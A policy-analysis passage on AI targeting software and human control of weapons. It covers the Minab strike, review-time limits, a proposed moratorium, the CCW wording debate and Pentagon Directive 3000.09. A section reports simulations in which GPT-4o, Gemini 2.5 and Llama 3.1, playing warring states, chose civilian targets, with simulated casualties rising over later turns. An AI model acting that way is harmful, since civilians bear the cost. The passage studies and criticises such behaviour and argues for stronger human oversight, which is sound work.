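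By the same calculation, spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets in Iran would take 500 hours. Central Command's old civilian-harm team of ten could have done that in a little over a week, but the one person left would have needed more than twelve weeks. Unlike the column of lorries near the town, these targets were not fleeting, so staff could have checked a building at any time in the preceding months.

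Rearranging the formula gives the minutes available for each review as 60 × reviewers ÷ recommendations per hour. Approval becomes nominal when that is less time than the reviewer needs for a check that could lead them to refuse. The minimum time therefore varies with the check needed. Confirming that a target is male takes very little time, but it catches only the women the system has listed by mistake and misses every man listed by mistake.

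More time would not always help a reviewer. An officer at Central Command could have studied the Minab record for an hour without finding the analyst's note, because it was in another system. A recent satellite image might have settled the matter in minutes. Human Rights Watch says that secrecy, poor documentation and lack of training, as well as neural networks that nobody can interpret, can keep a reviewer from finding out where a recommendation came from.

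Automation bias can also affect reviewers who have plenty of time. Human Rights Watch, citing a 2024 study by Arthur Holland Michel for the ICRC, notes that it is a particular risk when the output matches what the user already expects. For example, a reviewer would expect a list of naval targets to include a building next to a naval base.

An army could measure officers' bias toward accepting the software's recommendations by planting wrong recommendations among sound ones in exercises. Half the officers would see each target as the software's recommendation, and half would see the same file without a recommendation. If the first group rejected fewer of the wrong targets, the difference would be the effect of the software's advice. Repeating the test with review times of 20 seconds, five minutes and half an hour would show how much this effect shrinks when officers have longer to decide.

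The US Air Force's figures from its battle-management trials, known as DASH, cover how quickly plans were produced, how many there were and how valid they were. To judge the value of human approval, one would also need to know how many bad recommendations the air battle managers saw and how many they rejected.

Even careful reviewers let more mistakes through when there is more to review. Suppose a staff nominates 50 targets a day, 4% of them wrongly, and reviewers catch nine out of ten of the wrong ones. One wrong target gets through every five days. If software raises nominations to 1,000 a day, four wrong targets get through every day even if the error rate and the reviewers' catch rate stay the same, and an officer comparing the two systems on accuracy alone would miss the increase.

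### The case that software protects civilians

Supporters of these tools argue that people also miss things, especially when they have more video and signals than they can look at. Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy secretary of defence, claimed that AI could "improve the quality and accuracy" of commanders' decisions as well as their speed. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) quotes her among the arguments for adoption. She was promoting the technology when she made this prediction, but it is plausible that AI could help by reviewing material that people don't have time to look at.

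The strike on the school in Minab is the best illustration of how AI could catch targeting errors. Evidence that the building was a school had been visible from space for years. A program that compared each record in the database with recent images and flagged every site that had changed could have caught the error, without the lapses that fatigue and boredom cause in human reviewers. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. Central Command has also tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

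This evidence is thin so far. "Some anomalies" could mean any number, and the source did not say how many stale records the new functions missed. The timing also supports a complaint by Human Rights Watch that armies are using the battlefield as a testing ground, since the check came only after the disaster it might have prevented.

A program that checks target records can also do harm if it leads people to stop checking the records themselves. Suppose 20 of 1,000 records are out of date, and staff working without the program would find ten of them.

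| Share of bad records the software finds | Staff keep checking | Staff stop checking |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 remain | 4 remain |
| 40% | 6 remain | 12 remain |

These invented figures assume that the software and the staff make unrelated mistakes. Good software helps even a complacent staff, leaving four errors instead of ten. Mediocre software helps a careful staff, but a complacent staff misses more errors with it than with no software. The officials' account of Minab resembles an extreme version of the bottom right-hand figure, with some people relying on a check that Palantir says was never its responsibility.

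Software could also protect civilians by saving time. If staff can prepare a target list in minutes instead of hours, they could use the time saved to verify the targets. But commanders decide how to use that time, and before the attack on Iran they were under orders to prepare a very large number of targets quickly. A fair comparison would need to count civilian deaths per strike with and without the software, for similar targets and review times. It would also need to count total deaths, which can rise even as deaths per strike fall if the number of strikes grows enough.

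### The proposed moratorium

Human Rights Watch, together with Stop Killer Robots, wants an immediate moratorium under which states would not use AI of any kind, generative models included, "as the basis for targeting decisions". They also want states to disclose at once what part AI plays in their use of force. The moratorium would last until states had taken four further steps:

- keep unreliable data, and data gathered in violation of human rights, out of systems that contribute to the use of force;
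- put all systems used in military operations under meaningful human control, at a speed and scale that users can mentally cope with;
- ensure that life-and-death decisions are deliberate and informed, and not automated in practice;
- require predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

Governments removed the last four qualities from the CCW text on autonomous weapons in September 2026, so this condition will be hard to meet.

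The moratorium is not quite a red line, because a state could eventually meet the conditions and resume. But while it lasted, it would go further than any limit on autonomous weapons now under negotiation, because it would cover software even when a person approves every recommendation.

The legal argument for it starts from the duty to take feasible precautions. Commanders often say that a fuller check was not feasible in the time they had. Human Rights Watch replies that an attacker should not be able to create the time pressure and then use it as an excuse. This argument is strong when the attacker chooses the day of the attack and the target is a building, but weaker when the enemy controls the timing, as when missiles are already in the air or a rocket launcher is about to drive away. Supporters of the software would add that an attacker who gives up speed may lose surprise, and the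 opening attack on Iran was meant to paralyse its forces before they could respond.

The phrase "as the basis" is harder to interpret. The moratorium clearly covers a program that itself nominates people as targets, as Lavender reportedly did. It probably does not cover a program that picks out vehicles in drone video for an analyst, who then decides which of them to investigate. A program that ranks a list of sites supplied by analysts is harder to classify, and this is close to what officials have described at Minab. The United States could say that it based the decision to strike there on an intelligence record that people had compiled, and that Maven only organised the record. On that reading, the moratorium would not have stopped the strike that critics most often cite in its favour.

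A broader wording, such as a ban on AI that "contributes to" targeting decisions, would close this gap, but it would also ban the program that compares old records with new images. The rule could instead allow software to remove a target from the list or require another review, but not to add a target or raise its priority. An error by such a program would usually spare a lawful target, which would harm the military effort but not civilians. Staff may treat the absence of a warning as approval, however, so the rule would also need to require a person to verify each target whether or not the software has flagged a problem.

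Governments that have built their operations around these tools are unlikely to accept either version. The Pentagon has made Maven central to its operations over the past year. Outsiders would also find it even harder to verify that a headquarters had switched it off than to inspect an autonomous weapon. A state could more easily adopt some of the conditions separately. For example, the requirement that speed and scale stay within users' capacities could become a minimum review time or a maximum number of recommendations per officer. An auditor could check compliance using staffing rosters and logs, which could prove that nobody had time to consider a target but not that anyone had considered it.

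### Judgements reserved for commanders

A narrower approach would let software recommend targets but keep certain judgements for people. The ones usually proposed are proportionality, changes to the rules of engagement, and the choice of a course of action (the overall plan for achieving an objective).

Reserving *proportionality* judgements for people has the clearest legal footing. Human Rights Watch argues that the law requires qualitative judgements that depend on context, and warns against replacing them with statistical inferences. Software can legitimately help estimate civilian harm, because the number of civilians likely to be in a building at noon is a question of fact. It cannot determine how many deaths the destruction of a radar would justify. The law sets no ratio for weighing deaths against military advantage, so a person has to make that judgement and answer for it.

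A ranking can contain a judgement about proportionality without anyone noticing. Suppose a program gives each target a score for military value and subtracts two points for every expected civilian death. The engineer who chose the number two has decided how to weigh civilian lives against military advantage for every target on the list, and a commander who works down from the top is applying that decision. A rule could require the software to show military value and expected civilian deaths separately and forbid it to combine them.

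A drafted legal justification has a similar effect. An officer who starts from a well-written case for a strike has to think of the objections without help. Having the software also draft the best case against the strike would be an easy improvement, although the software would still select which objections to include.

*Changes to the rules of engagement* are easier to reserve for humans. Commanders change these orders fairly rarely and in writing, so an army loses little by requiring a named officer to decide. A bad change also affects every later strike. If a headquarters raises the number of civilian deaths that a junior officer may accept, hundreds of approvals that each look lawful may follow.

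But some software settings work like rules of engagement, even if nobody calls them that. A program might display a possible fighter only when its confidence exceeds 90%. If a technician lowers this to 70% because commanders want more targets, that changes who is at risk, just as a new order from a general would. A limit that applies only to the formal rules would not cover this change, so setting the threshold would also have to count as a command decision, made by a named officer.

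*The choice of a course of action* is the hardest of the three to protect. Drinkall distinguishes software that improves a commander's picture of the battlefield from software that changes the range of decisions the commander considers by suggesting what to do. Thunderforge, an American project, is meant to use language models to draft operational plans and orders. Human Rights Watch's further examples are Israel's Fire Factory and dominAI, a planning tool whose makers have connected it to Maven.

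A commander who picks from the software's list formally makes the decision, even if the software has already narrowed the options. Suppose that a staff used to prepare three plans and now receives 90, the thirty-fold increase that the Air Force reported. At two minutes each, reading them takes three hours instead of six minutes. A busy commander will read only the first few, so the software's ranking eliminates most of the plans before anyone considers them. It would help if the commander had to write down the aim and the unacceptable outcomes before seeing the list, and if the staff prepared at least one plan without the software.

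A model's tendencies matter more when it drafts the options. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises, set in three regions, in which language models acted as the warring nations and chose targets over several turns. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. The measures included how often they chose civilian objects and a score for simulated civilian casualties, adapted from a planning value in military doctrine.

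All three models chose civilian objects as targets, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, nearly four times Gemini 2.5's average of 0.90. The average casualty score rose within a crisis, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late turns. A test that stopped after the first few turns would have missed most of that increase.

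These were older, off-the-shelf models, and Drinkall does not claim that the results predict the behaviour of systems adapted for military use. The models also acted directly rather than advising people, and a competent staff might reject an adviser's worst ideas. The differences between models are the more useful result. An army that replaces one language model with another may change how much civilian harm its draft plans allow, even with the same orders and the same officer approving the plans. Testing both models on the same set of crises before the change would at least reveal the difference, and someone with command authority could then decide whether to accept it.

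## What counts as human control

Minimum review times and caps on recommendations turn the general principle that people should control the use of force into rules an army can follow. Governments and campaigners have argued for more than a decade about how to word that principle. The best-known version is "meaningful human control". The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", UN drafts up to 2026 used "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and officials often settle for "a human in the loop". A text from the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, adds "significant" and "effective" control to the list. These similar phrases would permit different strikes.

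### From a British campaign to the UN drafts

Article 36, the British campaign group, introduced the term "meaningful human control" in April 2013 in a paper on British policy. Ministers had already promised that weapons would always be under human control. The group wanted them to explain what kind of control they meant, and proposed that international law should require it to be meaningful in every individual attack. Richard Moyes, who led this work, later explained the word "meaningful" with two cases. He said that hardly anyone would accept a machine that used force with no human control, but that someone who presses a fire button whenever a computer signals, without understanding what is going on, doesn't really control the weapon either.

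The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly, probably because it is hard to oppose. Many delegations used it when the CCW parties first discussed autonomous weapons in 2014. By a meeting in September 2020, numerous states wanted a positive obligation to ensure such control, according to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Areas of Alignment* (2021). They also named many of the same elements, including predictability and limits on time and area.

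Campaigners used the phrase "meaningful human control" to define the weapons they wanted to ban. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019) called for a prohibition on weapons that select and engage targets without it. Under this definition, nobody can tell which weapons a treaty covers until governments agree on what control means. The CCW group later characterised autonomous weapons by what they can do and made human control a requirement for using them, so a weapon can count as autonomous and still be lawful.

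The United States never adopted the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control". A 2012 Pentagon directive instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and American diplomats have defended both "appropriate" and "judgment". In a 2018 working paper for the CCW talks, they argued that a homing missile gives its operator less manual control than an unguided one but carries out the operator's intention better. That is a good reason not to equate control with steering, but a weaker reason to drop the word "control", since an operator whose missile reliably hits the chosen target does control the result.

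"Context-appropriate human judgement and control" combined the Americans' "appropriate" and "judgement" with the campaigners' "control". Human Rights Watch (2025) called it a "related concept" to meaningful human control. Some campaigners saw it as a retreat. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists a side event at the September 2026 talks with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

### What would make control meaningful

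Article 36 (2016) proposed four elements:

- predictable, reliable and transparent technology;
- accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the context;
- timely human judgement and action, with the potential to intervene in time;
- accountability to a certain standard.

The group conceded that this list does not settle how much control is enough.

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre started from the weapons that armies already use. People have attacked targets they could not see since the invention of the catapult, so a definition that required a live view of the target would rule out much of ordinary warfare. They proposed three components of meaningful human control. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, operators know enough about the target, the weapon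 and the context to ensure that the action is lawful. Third, engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the army has trained the operators, so that the operators can control its use effectively.

Scharre had led the Pentagon working group that drafted the 2012 directive, and his and Horowitz's components are easy to reconcile with it. Unlike Article 36's third element, they do not require anyone to be able to intervene after launch. The difference matters most for a loitering munition that has lost its radio link. Horowitz and Scharre could accept its use if the commander knew enough before launch, while Article 36 would have to ask whether human control ended when the link was lost.

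Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and a founder of the campaign against killer robots, divided human control into five levels in 2016:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. Software offers a list of targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
3. Software selects a target, and a person must approve the attack.
4. Software selects a target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
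5. Software selects a target and attacks it without human involvement.

A person is in the loop at levels 1 to 3 and on the loop at level 4, but Sharkey did not accept every in-the-loop level as adequate control. He thought choosing from a list (level 2) could be acceptable if the person really deliberated. He rejected mere approval (level 3) because of automation bias.

Applying one of these levels to every weapon would cause problems. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argue that milder control may be enough for defences against incoming rockets, or for weapons that operate in very limited surroundings. They attribute to the Netherlands an approach that concentrates control before deployment and leaves the weapon unrestrained afterwards, which they find "deeply problematic" when civilians are nearby.

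*Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic IHRC, offers a moral reason for keeping the decision with people. It argues that people have "prudential judgment", the ability to apply broad principles and past experience to a particular situation, and that an autonomous weapon could hardly exercise it, however much data it processed. This claim was easier to defend in 2016, before language models could discuss the principles and facts of an unfamiliar case at length. Models can discuss a case well without judging it reliably, as their choices in simulated crises suggest, but the argument now needs evidence about how machines perform.

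### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), bases its definition of meaningful human control on the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an act if it came from their own decision-making process and that process could respond to good reasons for acting otherwise. The paper extends this idea to systems of people and machines, which must meet two conditions.

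*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A landmine fails this condition because it will explode under a child even if the soldier who laid it wanted to stop only enemy troops.

*Tracing* means that responsibility for what the system does leads back to at least one person involved in designing or using it. That person must understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

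Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack. A ship's missile defence could meet both while running automatically, if it distinguishes missiles from airliners and an officer who understands its faults has switched it on. A strike can fail the tracking condition even though a person approved it. At Minab, the analyst's note about changes at the site was in a system that was not connected to the targeting database. If the staff did not want to destroy a school, their combination of people, records and software could not respond to the most important fact about the site. An attentive officer at the end of the process could have changed that only by looking beyond the file.

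An army could roughly test both conditions. For tracking, engineers could show the weapon pairs of scenes that differ in one relevant fact, such as an army lorry with and without a red cross, and record how often its behaviour changes as the commander would want. For tracing, the officer who will deploy the weapon could predict what it will do in fifty unfamiliar scenes, and poor predictions would show that the officer does not understand the weapon well enough to take responsibility for it.

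Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to respond to relevant moral reasons, rather than to whatever its user wants. A program that produces as many targets as possible therefore doesn't meet this requirement merely because its commander wants that. Someone still has to decide whether, for example, destroying a radar is reason enough to risk five civilian lives. The theory can help identify where control has been lost, but it doesn't set the level of control that a treaty should require.

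### The responsibility gap

The tracing condition responds to an argument that the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow published in *Killer Robots* in 2007.

1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for wrongful deaths.
2. A sufficiently autonomous weapon makes choices that neither its programmers nor its commander can fully predict or control.
3. The programmers are not responsible for such a choice if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets.
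4. The commander is not responsible either, because it is unfair to blame people for choices they did not make and could not control.
5. Nor is the machine responsible, since nobody can meaningfully punish something that cannot suffer.
6. Nobody is therefore responsible, and using such weapons is wrong.

Critics usually attack the fourth premise. Commanders already answer for weapons they do not steer. An officer who shells a crowded market is responsible for where the shells land, even though the gunner cannot correct them in flight. Commanders also answer for subordinates, who make their own choices, if they knew or should have known that a crime was coming and failed to prevent it. On this view, an officer who releases an autonomous weapon takes responsibility for the risk, including the risk that it makes a choice nobody predicted.

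Sparrow argued that the comparison with artillery works only as long as the machine isn't really choosing, and that the more autonomous the weapon, the less fair it is to treat its choices like a commander's missed shots. But few weapons in use today are autonomous in his sense. A munition with a fixed image classifier can surprise its user, as a mine can, without having reasons of its own. His argument is stronger against a weapon that keeps learning after testing.

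Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller reply differently in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), arguing that a death for which nobody is to blame need not be a scandal. If engineers properly build a bridge to withstand all but the rarest floods, nobody is to blame when an extraordinary flood destroys it. Regulators could likewise set a tolerable failure rate for autonomous weapons and hold people responsible for exceeding it. This works best if the people at risk had a say in the standard, as users of a bridge might, but civilians in an enemy's town have no say.

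The artillery reply does not close the legal part of the accountability gap. A war crime normally requires intent, or at least some awareness of the danger. If a commander used a well-tested weapon in good faith and it killed a family, there may have been no crime. The commander's state still has to pay compensation if the attack broke the law, but this obligation is little help to victims when the state denies any violation.

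The UN's December 2025 draft repeated that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". The chair told Reuters in March that some governments wanted new rules to bridge supposed accountability gaps in international humanitarian law. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful control. That seems right about blame, because a government can name a responsible officer for every weapon, but an officer who had no way to foresee or prevent what happened is only a scapegoat. The draft's more practical proposals were understandable displays, instructions, and training in the weapon's limitations, which would at least make it fairer to blame someone who ignored them.

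Even when people make every decision, it can also happen that no one is responsible for the outcome. Analysts, database staff, planners and reviewers all had a part in the strike on Minab, and each may have made only a small mistake. The tracing condition would require at least one person to understand the whole process well enough to answer for it, which would be hard to meet in a modern headquarters.

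### How the UN phrase changed in September 2026

During the last week of the UN talks, the chair proposed replacing "context-appropriate human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment", and the new phrase went into the final text. Türkiye used it to describe the text on the last day, and the United States did the same at the preparatory meeting a week later. The UN's automatic transcripts of the debate show what the delegations thought they were changing.

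The main dispute was about timing. Reaching Critical Will reported that in 2025 the chair asked whether people must always exercise control directly, while a weapon selects and engages its targets, or may do so indirectly, for instance beforehand. Israel objected that "human judgment and control", read as a single concept, suggested ongoing supervision of the weapon. It wanted to allow people to exercise judgement through the weapon's design and settings, the mission plan and the decision to activate. According to Italy's account of the adopted text in a later United Nations transcript, people exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly", so Israel seems to have got much of what it wanted.

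The new word order also weakened the link between "human" and "control". In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch strongly recommended attaching "human" to both nouns. Portugal insisted that control must be inherently human. Britain replied that human mechanisms are "only one facet" of the controls an army may need, and that the essential thing is to keep human judgement in applying the law. On Britain's view, a software limit that stops a munition from leaving its area counts as control, even though no person operates it.

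This loss may be smaller than it looks. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. France told the preparatory meeting that the report reaffirms human control over autonomous systems. Panama and Canada also preferred the old phrase but were willing to compromise. In return, supporters of a treaty got a requirement of control and human judgement that Russia, the United States and Israel allowed into a consensus text. Some supporters may not mind also losing the adjective "context-appropriate", since a commander could use it to argue that a fast battle calls for less control.

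The practical measures mattered more than the word order. Bangladesh complained that expressions such as "can limit" and "taking into account" could make safeguards optional, and that indirect control could become remote or procedural. New Zealand worried that a person might determine that an attack was lawful without having to do anything about it. Canada did not consider the measures to be existing or cumulative obligations. The ICRC insisted that all of them were necessary, even if the details varied, and pointed out that the draft set no maximum area or time. The ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt also asked the chair to restore a reference to the number of engagements, which his new proposals had left out.

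The ICRC had conceded to the meeting, though, that IHL does not necessarily require people to control the weapon directly. They must control its effects in the circumstances of a particular attack, by anticipating, directing and limiting them. This test is sensible because it covers both an unguided shell and an autonomous munition. It also means a commander may meet the requirement before launch and then have no further contact with the weapon.

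Singapore objected to another proposal, which would have required people to keep the capacity to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". An air defence system may have only seconds to stop a missile, too little time for anyone to intervene meaningfully. That is a convincing reason not to require approval of each interception, but the crew could still switch the system off between attacks or when an airliner is due. A clause about the operation as a whole could require them to keep that ability without requiring anyone to react within seconds.

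Türkiye stated that the references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing IHL, and that nobody should read them as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to a United Nations transcript. The ICRC would largely agree with both statements, but it and Türkiye would disagree about what existing law demands. The chair's drafts reflected this uncertainty. In the December 2025 version, he moved the phrase on control and human judgement from the part on existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons, as Acheson reported.

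Russia's view that each state should choose its own forms of control leaves even more room for interpretation. Few would object if this means only that a navy and an infantry brigade need different procedures. But if it means that no other government may call a procedure inadequate, a state can comply by declaring that its existing practices count as human control.

### Four cases

The table applies each wording to four attacks, assuming that each target is lawful. The answers for the vaguer phrases follow their supporters' interpretations, so another government could fill in some cells differently.

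| Wording | Strike approved after study | Recommended target approved in 20 seconds | Munition given an area and a target class | Missile defence in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Allowed | Normally forbidden | Allowed only within tight limits | Usually allowed |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Allowed | Doubtful; outside the UN draft | Allowed if the user can anticipate and limit the effects | Allowed |
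| Control and human judgment | Allowed | Doubtful; outside the UN text | Allowed, with indirect control | Allowed |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Allowed | Depends on what counts as appropriate | Allowed if commanders judged enough beforehand | Allowed |
| Human in the loop | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A strike counts as human-controlled under every proposed wording if an officer approves it after looking at recent images, asking where the information came from and considering the civilians nearby. The officer could still make the wrong decision.

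Moyes's example of the button-presser was meant to exclude a twenty-second approval, but "human in the loop" permits it. The UN phrases do not cover such an approval when the weapon is an ordinary bomb, because they apply only to autonomous weapons. Time alone does not determine whether a human has control. An officer who has watched a rocket launcher for an hour may need only a few seconds to approve a strike when it starts to move, while an officer who sees a name for the first time has little basis for refusing.

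The munition example is the most useful for comparing the wordings. A requirement for meaningful control over each individual attack depends on what counts as an attack. If the whole mission is one attack, the commander controls it by choosing the area, the time and the type of target. If each lorry the munition hits is a separate attack, nobody judged any of them individually. Horowitz and Scharre's components could allow a short search over an empty road and forbid a day-long search near a town, whereas requiring a human "in the loop" forbids both.

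Missile defence in automatic mode has no human in the loop, but few governments would give it up. Adding one would not necessarily make it safer. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a returning British Tornado, killing both crew members, after the system misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile. According to the British inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

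"Human in the loop" is the easiest wording to apply, but it produces the worst results. It allows a person to approve strikes without reviewing them, and it would also prohibit a ship from defending itself automatically. The other wordings can produce better results, but only if someone adds limits that the phrases don't include.

### The price of agreement

A vague phrase can be useful in law. IHL depends on words such as "excessive" and "feasible", which nobody has managed to quantify. If diplomats had defined control in 2013 by the number of minutes an officer must spend on a target, the rule would not have covered swarms and might have outlawed ordinary missile defence. Vagueness also lets governments that disagree keep talking. Without it, the CCW group would probably not have adopted any text.

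According to *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025), Austria warned in September 2025, during an argument over how to define autonomous weapons, that adopting a low-quality definition for the sake of consensus could damage discussions for "decades or even centuries". The United States replied that the group needed both quality and consensus and could achieve both. The same disagreement about quality and consensus applies to defining human control.

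The vagueness of the phrase seems acceptable. Words like "reasonable" work in domestic law because judges apply them to one case after another until people know roughly what they mean. Courts rarely do this for weapons, and under Russia's approach each state would judge its own procedures. The phrase therefore needs more specific measures attached to it than a domestic law would. The real defect of the September text was that it weakened those measures, and restoring the word "meaningful" would not fix that.

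The CCW group now has two years to develop an instrument, and it could follow Amoroso and Tamburrini's advice to write different rules for different uses. Automatic missile defence might need only a crew that can switch it off and a zone clear of civilian aircraft. A munition searching near a town might need a maximum search area, a maximum search time and a limit of one strike. These limits would be hard to set because a safe search time depends on how often the munition mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one, and armies are unlikely to publish that error rate.

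## National policy on human judgment and the argument from speed

The American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued to its own staff in 2012 and revised in 2023. The Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered it to do so. Those who want looser rules argue mainly that future attacks will come too fast for people to decide, so a force that insists on human decisions would lose.

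### How Directive 3000.09 works

The directive began as a safety procedure and is still mostly one. When the first version came out, the Federation of American Scientists quoted its aim of minimising failures "that could lead to unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or things that nobody meant to target.

The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by who selects the target. A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only individual targets, or a "specific target group" such as a particular formation of tanks, that an operator has selected. A weapon that looks for any tank of a certain model is *autonomous*, because a model is a class of targets, not a specific group. An autonomous weapon is *operator-supervised* if operators can stop it before it does unacceptable damage. In September 2026, the chair of the UN talks drew almost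 the same line between a category of targets and a specific group.

U.S. policy requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites a 2018 U.S. paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, whose meaning can differ even between functions of the same weapon. The judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use the weapon, so a person can assess the area, decide to launch, and then leave the weapon to operate autonomously. In a separate note on the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, the Congressional Research Service (2026) states that the requirement does not mean a human must be in the loop.

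The directive also requires realistic tests against an enemy who is trying to defeat the weapon. If a weapon cannot finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must break off or seek the operator's input. Trained operators must be able to understand its displays, and the relevant staff must be able to audit its data sources. The directive gives no maximum error rate. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which leaves the department to decide what is acceptable.

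Most autonomous weapons also need a senior review before formal development and another before the forces receive them. In the first, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. In the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The officials check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. If engineers later change the algorithms or the intended targets substantially, the weapon needs a new review.

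Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, or installations with people in them, against attacks that are very fast or very numerous;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming.

The last three exemptions apply only to weapons that act against equipment ("materiel"). An autonomous weapon that searches for soldiers therefore needs the review unless the deputy secretary of defence waives it for urgent military need. This is the closest the directive comes to the ICRC's line between people and objects, but it only adds scrutiny for weapons that target people and does not ban them.

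| Weapon and use | Class under the directive | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Loitering munitions sent against a column the staff have seen | Semi-autonomous, if procedures make it likely that they find only that column | No |
| The same munitions searching a ten-kilometre square for army lorries | Autonomous | Yes |
| The same munitions searching the square for soldiers | Autonomous | Yes |
| A ship's gun firing automatically at missiles while the crew supervises | Operator-supervised, for defence | No |
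| Maven ranking targets for an air campaign | Probably not a weapon system | Directive does not apply |

The directive does not put any category of weapon off-limits. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Breaking Defense later reported that the revision added a flowchart and a working group and lengthened the text from 15 pages to 24, but imposed no major new limits. Senior officials have not confirmed whether the United States has autonomous weapons of this kind, but they have said that it may have to develop them if its competitors do.

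Unlike a ban, a review can catch a badly designed weapon that falls outside every forbidden category and approve a harmless one that a broad ban would stop. But the reviewers work for the department that wants the weapon, and the public does not see their reasons. Congress receives some information about the process. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, report annually until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, and, under the defence act for fiscal 2026, disclose waivers.

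The directive's largest omission is decision support software, which it leaves out by excluding systems "that are not weapon systems". *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the AI-enabled kill chain, including the software that merges sensor data and selects targets, as a weapon system in its own right. Even then, a system whose recommendations an officer approves would probably count as semi-autonomous under the present definitions, so it would still escape the senior review. But it would have to meet the rules on testing and auditable data, which might have helped at Minab, where the error came from an old record.

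### The doctrine, the memorandum and the missing revision

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures American forces use to choose what to attack, but did not announce it. The document is not classified, but the latest public edition dates from 2018. According to Bloomberg, which obtained the new text and reported on it in June, a chapter on the future of targeting predicts a move from humans starting actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

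It is unclear from the published extracts whether an "action" includes firing a missile at a suspicious lorry or only pointing a satellite at it. If it includes firing, the first phrase describes a human on the loop and the second a human out of the loop. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and concludes that the "serious moral and legal dilemmas" require unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not supply any. Vestner had suggested using doctrine to prohibit handing certain functions to AI, but the Pentagon used it here to prepare staff for handing over more.

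A Pentagon official assured Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Both statements describe the present, so neither contradicts a chapter about the future. The first depends on which decisions count as "critical". The second is hard to reconcile with ships' guns that fire automatically at missiles, unless the official did not count their older software as AI.

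In May, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and one of the directive's reviewers, said it needed updating. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year after that.

The memorandum sets few requirements for the revised directive, which must ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command and be consistent with a general policy of removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. That policy also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllability means being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A weapon that struck the wrong building could meet this definition if its operators noticed and switched it off before it struck another. The phrase "appropriate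 levels of human judgment" does not appear in the memorandum, so the Pentagon could keep or drop it in the revised directive.

The memorandum also rescinded the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum-25 "and associated guidance". That guidance had listed prohibited uses of AI, including removing the human from the loop in decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration had repeated the promise to keep a human in the loop for those decisions weeks earlier, in its report to the NPT conference, but that report is not a military order.

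The 90 days ended on about 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive since then, although it could have issued one quietly, as it did with the targeting doctrine. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the pending revision should update the definitions because people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

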